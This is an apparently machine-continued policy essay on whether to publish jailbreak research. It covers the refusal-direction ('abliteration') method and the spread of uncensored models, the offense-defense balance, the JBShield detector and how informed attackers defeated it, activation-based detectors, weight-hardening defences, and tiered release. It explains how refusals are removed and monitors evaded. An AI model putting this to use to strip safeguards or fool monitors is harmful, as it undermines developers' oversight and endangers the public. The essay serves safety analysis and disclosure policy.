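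For 17 months the method was public, but most people who might have wanted an uncensored model did not use it to make one. The paper's direct effect therefore looks modest, while its indirect effect, through the tool, may be large. The team did not write the tool, but "marginally" was a poor forecast of what others would do with such a simple method.

The paper's share of the indirect effect depends on how soon someone else would have found the method. In the preview post, the team lists earlier studies in which researchers had identified internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, and had erased other concepts from models. Another group could well have combined these ideas. If that had taken six months, publication might have brought the tool forward by about six months. Much more of the effect would be due to the paper if the delay had been several years. The shorter delay is more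 likely, given the number of groups working on similar problems, but we can't check this directly.

### What data would isolate the effect?

A researcher could learn more from monthly counts of original models, separated by method and excluding compressed copies. If the paper increased the total, it should have risen above its earlier trend in the summer of 2024. If the number of models made with the refusal-direction method rose while the number made by fine-tuning fell by the same amount, people were mainly switching methods.

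The series would also need to account for new base models, since a popular release in the same month could produce the same rise. One way is to count the uncensored versions of each base model that appeared in the first 60 days after its release, then compare base models released before and after April 2024. Account histories would help estimate the unknown s. A producer who had already published fine-tuned models would probably have continued without the new method, but one whose first upload used it might not have started otherwise.

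Sokhansanj has released the data and collection code, including the dates when users created the repositories, so the test for a break in the trend could begin now. It would be limited by missing labels and by the accounts and models that sometimes disappear from Hugging Face. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data, so a researcher starting later would miss it.

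### Was the risk of misuse low?

The premise about risk concerned the models available in 2024, but people can apply a published method to later models too. 10a Labs found one account that used the automated tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. The 2024 study's team recognised part of this problem when they warned that the risk could soon become significant.

By 2026, that warning looked better founded than the earlier reassurance. The British estimate put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which WYSU cites, put them less than a year behind the best closed models. By May 2026, advanced closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were becoming good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. If either estimate holds, open-weight models will have similar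 abilities by spring 2027 at the latest, and possibly before the end of 2026. People could then remove those models' refusals with a method that has been public since 2024.

Most uncensored models are much less capable than that. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on laptops and consumer graphics cards, make up 41 percent of the entries that 10a Labs found. The total number of uncensored models therefore overstates how many could help with a difficult attack.

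Evidence of actual misuse is also limited and anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Developers can't monitor private use, so the lack of stronger evidence doesn't show that misuse is rare.

10a Labs searched software on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model, 411 of which it classed as explicitly malicious. But new applications began to multiply in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, as a popular service made models easier to install. This suggests that a shortage of uncensored models had not been holding developers back, which weakens the case that publishing a new way to make them led to harm.

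### Did the evidence reach people who decide on open release?

Evidence that safeguards are fragile reached lawmakers, but late and indirectly. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended an NCITE demonstration of models altered by the refusal-direction method. WYSU reports that one of them, Andy Ogles, said he was frightened by how readily available some of the material was. A demonstration using fine-tuned models could have shown the same weakness. The lawmakers were also reacting to altered models already in circulation, which are part of the harm from publication as well as evidence for its benefits.

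Attending a demonstration is also very different from changing a decision. The premise would have stronger support if a developer had delayed an open release or changed its safeguards because of the 2024 study, but there is no such case in the NPR report or the three counts.

### The finding and the demonstration

Arditi and colleagues were probably right to publish the finding. Attackers could already get much the same result by fine-tuning, another group might soon have discovered it, and researchers learned something about refusal that they had not learned from fine-tuning.

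The case for releasing a runnable demonstration at the same time is weaker. A reader could learn that safeguards were fragile from the explanation and the measured results. Ready-made code is more useful to people who want to use the method than to people who want to know that it works. Lin and colleagues attributed 548 models to the method. The descriptions of 180 of these named the script used to make them, and they named only six scripts in total. A few shared scripts can support a lot of copying, although Lin and colleagues don't say whether any of the six came from the original team.

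Holding the code back would have made the results harder to check and might have gained little time, since a specialist could have rebuilt the method from the explanation. The team could have shared the code privately with other researchers for a few months, which would have still allowed most of the checking and perhaps delayed casual use slightly. The evidence does not show that this modest precaution would have prevented the later growth.

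Releasing the code was also the less reversible choice. 10a Labs found that other users made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, so removing a model from its maker's account leaves most versions of it available.

A team with a comparable finding in 2026 would need more than the 2024 argument to justify publishing. It could say with even more confidence that people already know how to remove safeguards, but it would need to show what its method adds beyond what a free automated tool already does. It would also have to judge the risk from both the open-weight models available at publication and those likely to appear while the method still works.

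## Do defenders gain more than attackers from open publication?

The case for publishing the 2024 refusal study depended partly on the defences that others could build from it. Publication improves security only if those defences prevent more harm than the same knowledge enables. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge which effect is larger. They take the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and apply it to a piece of knowledge. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Openness has other benefits, such as faster scientific progress, so a team could conclude that a paper helps attackers more and still have good reason to publish it.

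### What tips the balance

A publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other, or if they lack the skill, equipment or money to apply it. Attackers may also be able to use defensive knowledge, for instance by studying a detector's design to avoid detection.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what a team releases. An insight matters most to experts who nearly had it themselves, and code to people who couldn't have written it from the paper.

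The same two questions apply to defenders, who also need a solution. They benefit more if disclosure brings more people to work on the problem, and if an effective solution exists and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Publishing a software vulnerability after warning its maker tends to help defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own.

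Other fields have no equivalent of a software patch. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

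AI researchers have often borrowed disclosure practices from software security without checking whether they fit. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019, it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to argue for full release. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

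Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply directly to refusal, which is part of the model and which developers can try to fix technically, so the factors they consider need to be reassessed for jailbreak research.

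### Refusal in closed and open-weight models

Without publication, outsiders would know little about a closed model's refusal mechanism, but most published findings concern open-weight models, which attackers can examine as freely as anyone else. Few attackers could have discovered these methods themselves, but many more could rebuild one from a paper. However, attackers could already remove refusal from open-weight models by fine-tuning them.

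Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should not rely on the claims that another group will soon publish the same thing or that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They say a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This challenges part of the case for publishing the 2024 study, since likely rediscovery was one reason to think that its publication changed little.

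It is convincing to exclude the argument that another team would publish anyway. If every team reasoned this way, the field would publish everything, including findings that restraint could have delayed by years. It is less convincing to exclude the argument that a paper adds almost nothing to methods already in public use, because a field could sensibly adopt a rule allowing such papers. However, small additions accumulate, so a team applying the rule would need to consider how convenient its method is as well as how novel its result is.

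Closed and open-weight models differ more sharply in what an attacker can do with a finding. An attacker who knows which internal signal carries refusal in a closed model must still find a request that affects that signal, without being able to see the internal effect, and the developer can log every attempt. With an open-weight model and published code, the attacker has almost everything needed to use the finding.

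Large developers of closed models probably need publication least among defenders, because they employ interpretability researchers and can examine their own systems. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about Facebook and misuse of its platform. Academics and smaller developers gain more, and publication also lets them check a large developer's claims.

No known fix works like a software patch. Arditi and colleagues found the single-direction weakness in all 13 models they tested, which suggests that it comes from how training produces refusal rather than from a mistake in one product. Developers can retrain a model or add detectors, but these measures lower an attacker's success rate without removing the weakness.

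The comparison with software fails most clearly when developers need to deliver a fix. They can fix a closed model for everyone at once, but they cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users of ordinary downloaded software install patches because the flaws endanger them. People who run uncensored models want the flaw, so those the fix is meant to stop have no reason to install it.

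On these factors, publishing an explanation of how refusal works probably favours defenders of closed models, at least once the developer has had time to respond. For open-weight models, it helps attackers first, and defenders catch up only if the explanation leads to models that are harder to alter.

### An earlier argument about a different harm

Interpretability researchers had already argued about a different risk of publication in 2023, mainly on forums for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some feared that understanding neural networks would help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. One example was a model architecture from December 2022 that processed long texts with less computation, and whose designers cited interpretability research as an inspiration. Others answered that no such advance had yet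 made a lasting difference to the leading models.

Some participants thought no general rule would work. They wanted each team to weigh how much a finding helped alignment against how much it helped capabilities, show risky findings to a few trusted people first, and publish the rest widely. They also expected a few decisions to account for most of the impact, so a run of harmless minor papers would be weak evidence that the next major one would be harmless.

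A more cautious proposal was a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more capable systems. Its advocates accepted that withholding results from the public would slow research. They thought the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, but expected it to reach them before solving the safety problem.

Many of the replies favoured publication. One argument was that open research would help interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people worked on it. Others were that secrecy would discourage newcomers, and that users would improve interpretability tools through thousands of small corrections, as they do with other software. The counter-argument was that making systems capable is easier than aligning them, so an insight useful for both would mostly advance capabilities. Another suggestion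 was that researchers should avoid work too dangerous to publish.

Barez and colleagues address misuse more directly in their 2026 survey and favour responsible handling over restriction. They argue that openness lets independent researchers replicate results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They also recommend that developers combine several different kinds of safeguards and test them against adversaries who know exactly how they work. With open-weight models, an ordinary user can be such an adversary.

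The arguments from 2023 apply unevenly to jailbreak research because the harms arise differently. A company needs a lot of money and computing power to turn an insight into a more capable model, and the insight's contribution is hard to trace. But one person with a laptop can apply a bypass to an existing model on the day the bypass is published.

Interpretability had produced few capability gains by 2023, but that record is no reassurance about jailbreak research. The refusal-direction method worked from the start, and thousands of uncensored models followed. A newcomer can also do real harm without any original insight by making a known bypass easy to use. Participants told newcomers that a first project was very unlikely to affect capabilities, which is reasonable advice about capabilities but does not apply to this risk.

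The argument from numbers also changes, because it compared the sizes of two research communities, and most people who make uncensored models are not researchers. For them, the relevant number is how many can use a method, which depends on how it is packaged. Having many users still helps improve a tool, but this applies equally to tools for removing refusal.

Avoiding dangerous work altogether is harder to recommend in jailbreak research, because a developer may need to know whether its safeguard fails. Researchers can test the safeguard and tell the developer without publishing, so sharing findings within a trusted network remains an option. The main weakness of such a network is that nobody knows in advance who will build the defences, and the following case shows why that matters.

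### A defence that reads internal signals

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that monitors a model's internal activations as it processes a request. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) first asked whether a model fails to detect that a disguised request is harmful. They used the difference in activations between plainly harmful and harmless requests as a "toxic" signal, and the difference between jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests as a "jailbreak" signal.

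Jailbreaks activated both the toxic signal and the jailbreak signal. The model still detected the harm, but the jailbreak signal pushed it towards compliance. This fits the separation between harm and refusal signals described in *Minionese*. Zhang and colleagues turned the result into a simple rule that flags a request if both signals exceed their thresholds. A second part of the system then strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal, so that the model itself generates a safe answer.

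Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five open models against nine kinds of jailbreak. The detector was 95 percent accurate on average, and the full system cut the average attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent. Calibration required 30 examples of each kind of jailbreak. They released their code and data.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that attackers who knew how JBShield worked could defeat its detector on Llama-3-8B, with success rates of up to 53 percent in the main tests, where the original paper had reported zero.

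The original result of zero came from a test that was also meant to represent an informed attacker. Derya and Sunar write that the JBShield paper did not describe this test in detail and that they found no public code for it. Readers therefore could not judge how hard the team had tried to break its own system. Publishing the defence allowed outsiders to discover its weakness, and a fuller account of the failed attack might have helped them discover it sooner.

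### How the replacement detector works

Derya and Sunar built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, directly on the refusal-direction finding. The detector measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction at three layers, for each of the last five word fragments of a request. This gives 15 numbers, which the researchers call a fingerprint. The detector then works as follows:

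1. The developer records fingerprints for 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among them.
2. For each group, the developer calculates the average fingerprint and how the 15 numbers normally vary together.
3. When a new request arrives, the detector measures how far its fingerprint lies from each group and keeps the smaller distance.
4. It flags the request if that distance is greater than the distance for 95 percent of the calibration requests.

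The detector is meant to flag requests that resemble neither the harmful group nor the harmless one. A plainly harmful request resembles the harmful group, so the detector doesn't flag it, but the model should refuse it on its own.

The third step uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number usually varies. If f is the new fingerprint, μ the group's average and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the distance is √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)). Suppose a fingerprint had two unrelated numbers instead of 15, and harmless requests averaged 0.30 and 0.20, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.02. A request scoring 0.40 and 0.30 differs from both averages by 0.10. The first difference is one standard deviation and the second is five, so the distance is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, and the request is unusual mainly because of its second number.

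Covariance matters because the 15 numbers are related. If two of them normally rise together, a request in which one rises while the other falls is suspicious even when each is within its usual range.

### How well does it work?

Derya and Sunar ran every test on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024. They used 100 new harmless requests, 100 new harmful ones and 164 jailbreaks from their attack on JBShield. They then tried 50 examples of each of nine standard jailbreaks.

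| Jailbreaks tested | Number | New detector | JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to defeat JBShield | 164 | 100% | About 0% |
| Five standard types | 250 | 100% on each | 97–100% |
| Collected from social media | 50 | 96% | 91% |
| GCG | 50 | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 50 | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | 50 | 58% | 77% |

JBShield averaged about 95 percent across the nine standard types, and the new detector about 90. JBShield had the advantage of examples of each type, and its design assumes the developer knows which type is coming. The new detector did worst on PAIR, whose fluent requests produce fingerprints close to those of harmless ones. A developer worried mainly about jailbreaks like PAIR would gain nothing by switching from JBShield to the new detector.

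The researchers then attacked their own detector, assuming an adversary who knew its measurements, calibration and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The test used 100 requests, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3 to 14 percent.

That is a large improvement, though JBShield's designers also reported complete success against an informed attacker. Outside researchers need to test the new figure as they tested JBShield's. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that others have defeated Mahalanobis detectors based on raw activations, using a form of model access that the two did not test.

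They explain the detector's resistance by arguing that an attacker has to suppress the refusal signal to get an answer but preserve it to look harmless. But harmless requests don't normally trigger refusal, and Arditi and colleagues found that a jailbreak brought the signal down to about the harmless level. The paper also defines the refusal direction as the harmful average minus the harmless average, so harmful requests must on average lie further along it. Yet it reports positive values for harmless requests and negative values for harmful ones, which suggests a reversed sign somewhere. Reversing the sign would not change the distances or the detection rates, but the proposed conflict between the attacker's two aims depends on the sign.

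The researchers also credit the use of several layers. A single-layer version still detected 98 percent of the jailbreaks made to defeat JBShield, so the extra layers added little in that test. They might matter more against an informed attacker, but the reported attacks on the detector all targeted the three-layer version.

False alarms could limit the new detector's use, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 about detection systems generally. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are jailbreaks. A detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of other requests raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 51 is correct. At a stricter threshold with 1 percent false alarms, the new detector caught 81 percent of the 164 jailbreaks. At that rate it would catch 81 of the 100 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so one flag in 13 would be correct. The 1 percent figure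 comes from only 200 legitimate requests, so it represents about two mistakes. A developer could tolerate these rates if a flag led to a closer check instead of an automatic refusal.

### Who gained from the openness?

Derya and Sunar used the 2024 refusal finding both to defeat JBShield and to build its replacement, and they published both results. Since JBShield is a research proposal, an attack on it endangers few people directly. Before relying on a similar detector, developers who were considering one learned that it could fail.

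The case also counts against keeping such findings within a trusted network. Researchers at universities in Wuhan, Buffalo, Xi'an and Hong Kong developed JBShield, and researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts developed its replacement. A network of alignment researchers formed in 2023 might have included none of them. However, they needed only the explanation of the refusal direction and the way to measure it, not a ready-made uncensored model.

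Other detectors draw on the same line of research. Derya and Sunar describe HiddenDetect, a 2025 system that compares a model's activations with a refusal signal built from words such as "sorry" and "unable". *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks activations while the model writes its answer, giving developers another chance to catch a jailbreak that looked harmless at first. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that detectors tied to one layer or to a fixed refusal signal are brittle against informed attackers, and that the most informative layers vary between models and even between requests. Derya and Sunar's detector reads more than one layer, but those layers are fixed.

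All of these systems depend on the developer running the model itself, so they do little for open-weight releases.

### Can developers harden open weights?

Several defences from 2026 try to protect a model's weights, before release, against abliteration, the common name for removing refusal with the refusal-direction method. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to make the refusal direction harder to extract. On Llama-3-8B, the edit raised the refusal score after an attack by only 2.16 points and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than half a percentage point. On Gemma 2 9B, the refusal score rose by 14.7 points, but the model lost more ability. Gemma still produced harmful output at close to the unprotected model's rate, so the extra refusals did not clearly make it safer.

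*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also edits finished weights, in this case to add decoys. It needs only a small set of prompts and no retraining, so a developer could apply it to many releases quickly. The protected model runs at its normal speed. The method includes a further edit to stop the protected model from refusing harmless requests. This edit removes a direction associated with excessive refusal, which is the same basic operation that attackers use.

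*INSEP* (2026) presents a defence that targets the measurement the attack depends on. An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. The defence makes the two sets of activations harder to tell apart along that direction, so refusal has to rely on other structure that the usual edit leaves intact.

*INSEP* also gives a reason to be cautious about earlier successes. It reports that no previous defence against abliteration had been tested against more than one attack of this family or on more than five base models. Its evaluation compares seven defences against five attacks on eight base models, and separates real refusals from cases in which the attack has merely damaged the model's output, which can otherwise be mistaken for successful defence.

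These methods are the best evidence that publication can eventually help defenders of open-weight models, since all of them required a public account of the refusal direction. But they defend only against attacks that extract this direction, and an attacker who fails to extract it can still try fine-tuning.

Hiding the direction may also make monitoring harder. Derya and Sunar's detector works because harmful and harmless requests leave different traces along the refusal direction, and *INSEP* is designed to reduce that difference. A company that both runs a model as a service and releases its weights might therefore need to serve a version that its monitors can read and release another that gives attackers less to measure.

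## Which results and materials do researchers release, and which do they hold back?

JBShield needed example jailbreaks to calibrate its detector, but JBShield's replacement needed none. Defenders use different parts of a study for different purposes, so researchers can decide item by item what to release.

### What each side gains

| Material | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
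| Average success rates | A warning that safeguards fail, and a way to follow progress | Almost nothing |
| Results for each model | Knowledge of which products need work, and pressure on their developers | A list of easy targets |
| Internal measurements | Evidence about which signals a monitor should read | Knowledge of what a monitor reads |
| Locations of components | A way to check whether refusal depends on a few parts | Targets for an intervention, given the weights |
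| Extracted directions | A reference for a detector | An ingredient for removing refusal from that model |
| Attack prompts | Test cases for a repair | A working bypass until developers block it |
| Harmful answers | A check on the scoring | The harmful information, if it is correct |
| Code | Quick replication and tougher tests | The bypass without the skill to program it |
| Altered weights | A common test subject | A finished uncensored model |

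The most sensitive item depends on the kind of jailbreak. The prompt is the whole bypass when a jailbreak works through wording, but the activation direction and code matter most when it alters the model itself. A team that withholds prompts out of habit may be withholding the less sensitive material.

### Success rates and rankings

Aggregate figures can support useful conclusions while giving attackers very little help. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, Davies reported how long it took to break models' safeguards. Safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for those against other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. General capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance, so developers can't rely on greater capability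 alone to make a model resist jailbreaks.

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) makes two objections to a plain attack success rate. It shows that attacks succeeded but not which stage of the defence failed, and it hides partial leaks. For example, a model that refuses but still reveals 30 percent of the harmful information counts as having refused completely.

Suppose models A and B each answer 10 of 100 harmful requests in full. Model A reveals nothing in response to the other 90, while model B reveals 30 percent of the information each time. Both have an attack success rate of 10 percent, but the average share of information revealed is 10 percent for A and (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.3) ÷ 100, or 37 percent, for B. A team that publishes this average warns B's developer about partial answers, which the usual success rate doesn't count, without giving attackers a method.

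Results for named models are more sensitive. In 2026, a researcher who had accidentally found a universal jailbreak published its success rates on 23 models from seven companies. The nine most vulnerable models gave fully harmful answers to 84 to 100 percent of test questions, while several recent models gave none. An average over all 23 would have hidden this gap, which shows that much better safeguards already exist. The researcher acknowledged that naming vulnerable models also points attackers towards them. That risk seems acceptable here, since an attacker who has a jailbreak can easily try it on several models, whereas most customers and officials can't run such a test.

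The case for naming models is weaker when the samples are small. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an attacking model to hold one conversation with each of three leading chat models about each of five harmful goals. The attack succeeded in two of five conversations with one model and in one of five with each of the others. A single conversation accounts for the gap between 40% and 20%, so these percentages are a weak basis for ranking the models. Owiredu-Ashley warns readers not to treat any of the figures as a stable property of a model.

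### Measurements, locations and directions

Researchers often reduce an internal measurement to a single number before publishing it, which limits what defenders can do with it. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, note that earlier studies mostly used linear methods to detect jailbreak attempts, which look along straight lines in the space of activations. If a team publishes only each request's position along one such line, other researchers can't test whether a detector that combined signals in a more complicated way would catch more attempts. They could do so if the team published the full activations. Attackers could also use those activations to practise evading detection, but anyone who has an open-weight model can already record its activations themselves.

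The location of a component is more directly useful to an attacker. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues searched two open-weight models for sets of internal features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance, and say that this creates a jailbreak. Developers can use a list of these features to check whether refusal depends on only a few, which would make it fragile, but attackers can use the same list to choose what to switch off. A team could instead publish how many features it found and roughly how deep in the model they are, without identifying them. Other developers would still learn how concentrated refusal is, and could run a similar search on their own models.

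An extracted direction is a small file, usually a few thousand numbers, that works for only one model. Publishing it saves a specialist little work because the method for computing it is already public. It helps people who can run a script but couldn't adapt one to a new model, so it is most useful just after a model is released, before anyone has circulated an uncensored version.

### Harmful answers as evidence

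Harmful answers are the main evidence that a study's scoring was right, although they look like the easiest item to leave out because most readers don't need to see them. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tested how five small open-weight models responded to 75 questions about biology, some of them close to hazardous topics. Because of a fault, his scoring program labelled 29 of one model's answers as refusals. He rescored the stored answers and found that the model had not refused any of the questions. If he had kept only the totals, he would have had to repeat the experiment to find this out.

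Researchers can keep a model's harmful answers for checking without publishing them in full. The researcher who reported the universal jailbreak published short excerpts with the quantities and procedures removed, and asked a biologist to review a sample of the full text. The biologist judged that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the models had still given extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects. Most readers could not have judged this even with the full answers. The researcher also checked whether any responses that an automated judge had counted as successes began with a refusal. One model's only apparent success did, so it was probably a scoring error.

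### Four release decisions compared

The fourth case comes from a developer, Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal steps behind several behaviours of the company's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku, including refusal and one partly successful jailbreak.

| Study | What is public | What is held back | Access to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
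| DeLeeuw | Code, trained analysis tools, 53 questions, scores for all 75 | The 22 questions closest to hazardous topics | Signed attestation |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, logs, scores, the attacking model | Attack prompts and two of the five goals | Request to the author |
| Universal jailbreak | Success rates, redacted excerpts | The prompt and how its parts fit together | Request form for AI safety institutes and affected developers |
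| Lindsey and colleagues | Explanation, diagrams, the jailbreak prompt | Model weights | None |

#### Guarding the questions but not the score

DeLeeuw practises tiered release, publishing some material openly and giving the rest only to vetted people. His vetting is light because it relies on a signed promise about how the reader will use the data.

DeLeeuw's open tier includes the item he describes as risky, a score that measures whether a model's internal activity matches its visible response. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the observed activity and the activity normally expected for that type of response (a refusal, a hedge or an answer). A score of 0 means that the two patterns match perfectly, and 2 means that they are opposites. A refusal with a high score is shallow, because features linked to hazardous content are still active while the model refuses. DeLeeuw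 admits that an attacker could use the score as feedback when rewording a request. The withheld questions seem less dangerous, since he wrote them so that a lecturer could say them in a university biology class.

To limit misuse of the score, he relies on the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights and gives grounds for a civil claim, as ordinary open-source licences don't. That could deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous attacker can ignore it.

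The score may do little harm for now because it is unreliable. When DeLeeuw calibrated it on questions with a different framing, the order reversed, and harmless questions scored higher than those near hazardous topics. This unreliability also limits the score's value to defenders.

One researcher published some weaknesses at once because anyone could observe them in normal testing. For example, ordinary changes to formatting or answer length could make refusals disappear. He recommends telling the developer before publishing a new mechanism that an attacker could suppress to disable refusal. This distinction is useful because it depends on what a finding lets people do, whatever the researcher was looking for.

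#### Withholding prompts but releasing the machine that writes them

Owiredu-Ashley withholds the exact wording of the successful attacks because a precise template could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. However, the materials he lists for release include the attacking model, which he fine-tuned because ordinary models made poor attackers. In early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write attack prompts. Anyone who can run the attacking model can generate new prompts, so releasing it undoes much of the protection gained by withholding the wording. The model has 70 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, which keeps out casual users but not a well-funded group.

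Neither of the two withheld goals led to a successful attack on any of the three models. The paper names the goals that did succeed and the general kind of framing that worked. Withholding the two goals may still be right if their descriptions are themselves harmful, but it doesn't conceal a working attack. It also prevents readers from judging whether the models passed a difficult test or an easy one.

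He did not notify any developers because he had found no new technical vulnerability and the general approach was already in the literature. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for withholding the prompts. If their exact wording is useful enough to attackers that it should be kept secret, it is also useful to developers who could block it. A developer may know about a type of attack without knowing that a particular version still works on its current model.

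#### Publishing results without the recipe

The universal jailbreak began as part of a safety project. The researcher was building a tool to generate realistic records of misbehaving AI agents for training monitors, and planned to release the code. A few hours of changes turned the tool's instructions into a template that accepted any harmful question. If the researcher had released the code as planned, the essentials of a strong jailbreak would have become public inside code that nobody regarded as sensitive. The resulting advice is to threat-model research tools before release, by working out how someone could misuse them. This applies even to teams that don't think of themselves as studying jailbreaks.

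The researcher gave four reasons for publishing a limited account:

- Earlier papers had already documented every technique in the prompt.
- The results would help developers and inform the public.
- The prompt itself would stay private.
- The researcher had contacted affected developers first, where there was a way to do so.

The claim that the techniques were familiar is weaker than it looks, because the researcher also presents their combination as the contribution. People had known the techniques for years, but developers who had defended against each one separately could still be vulnerable to the combination. Most of the protection therefore comes from withholding how the techniques fit together.

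The researcher applied the same principle to an experiment that removed one part of the prompt at a time. The published results label the parts only by number, so readers can see how much each model's vulnerability depended on particular parts but can't use the figures to tune an attack. Developers who receive the private report can match the numbers to the parts and decide what to repair. This is probably the most useful technique in the four cases for other teams to copy, because it preserves the scientific result and withholds only what each number refers to.

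Both this researcher and Owiredu-Ashley argued that their techniques weren't new, but only one contacted developers. This was difficult because companies have different procedures and some have none. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls for effective reporting channels for outside researchers.

#### Explaining a mechanism that readers can't reach

Lindsey and colleagues give a much more detailed account of refusal than the other three studies. They found that features for particular dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which trigger the refusal. They suggest that the model learns about separate dangers in pretraining and that later training connects them. When they traced 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features had a consistent influence, and these fell into loose groups. They took this as a sign that refusal is more complicated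 than a single yes-or-no classifier.

The researchers also explained the jailbreak, which disguised its subject so that the model began to answer before recognising the request as harmful. Their explanation included experiments on the model's internal features, but outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't repeat these experiments or use them to make an uncensored model.

The paper prints the jailbreak prompt in full, along with the model's partial answer and a change that made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Anthropic can respond to the weakness in its own model, but readers can try the same prompt on other companies' models. A team working on a closed model may therefore need to be more careful about publishing its prompts than its internal findings.

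The method itself has since become available for open-weight models. Two months after the study, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library and a website where users could explore the results. By August, the site also let users change a model's internal features, according to Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025). These tools give defenders a much better chance to check and extend the method, and make it easier for others to experiment on models whose weights are public.

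### What omission costs

#### Tests on weak substitutes

DeLeeuw's study gives unusually direct evidence of what researchers lose by using mild questions. His original 22 questions near hazardous topics described a category of risk without asking for anything explicit, and one model, Gemma 2 2B, hedged on all of them. He then tried 100 explicit questions, produced with the help of an uncensored version of another model. Gemma refused 67 and answered 33, without hedging on any.

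| Questions near hazardous topics | Number | Answered | Hedged | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild wording | 22 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Explicit wording | 100 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The mild questions made it look as if the model never refused, when it refused most explicit requests. They also failed to reveal that it answered a third of those requests. A developer with only the mild set might have tried to fix the hedging and missed this more serious fault. DeLeeuw acknowledges that the wording caused the universal hedging, but his abstract and conclusion still report that the model never truly refused across the 75 questions.

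Developers testing a defence, as JBShield's designers did, face the same difficulty if they lack the strongest attack. A team that knows the universal jailbreak only from its public account can test each known component separately, but good results would reveal little about how the defence handles them combined. The companies that received the private report can test against the real prompt, while a university group developing a filter has to reconstruct the prompt or test without it.

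#### Results that nobody can repeat

Owiredu-Ashley's attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations. Even if these were a random sample of possible conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 52 percent, so the study needs replication more than most. Other researchers could run the released code to estimate the general success rate. But the attacking model's output is partly random, so a new run would produce different prompts, and researchers could not use it to confirm that the four reported successes happened as described or to find out whether the developers have since blocked those attacks.

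Closed models make results harder to reproduce, because a developer may change or withdraw a model before anyone obtains the prompts, and then no one can repeat the original test exactly. The stored conversations become the only direct evidence. An independent reader with private access to them could still check the scoring.

#### Claims taken on trust

Lindsey and colleagues say in the Claude study that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases. This disclosure helps readers set their expectations, but outsiders can't examine the other three-quarters to see whether they contradict the explanation of refusal.

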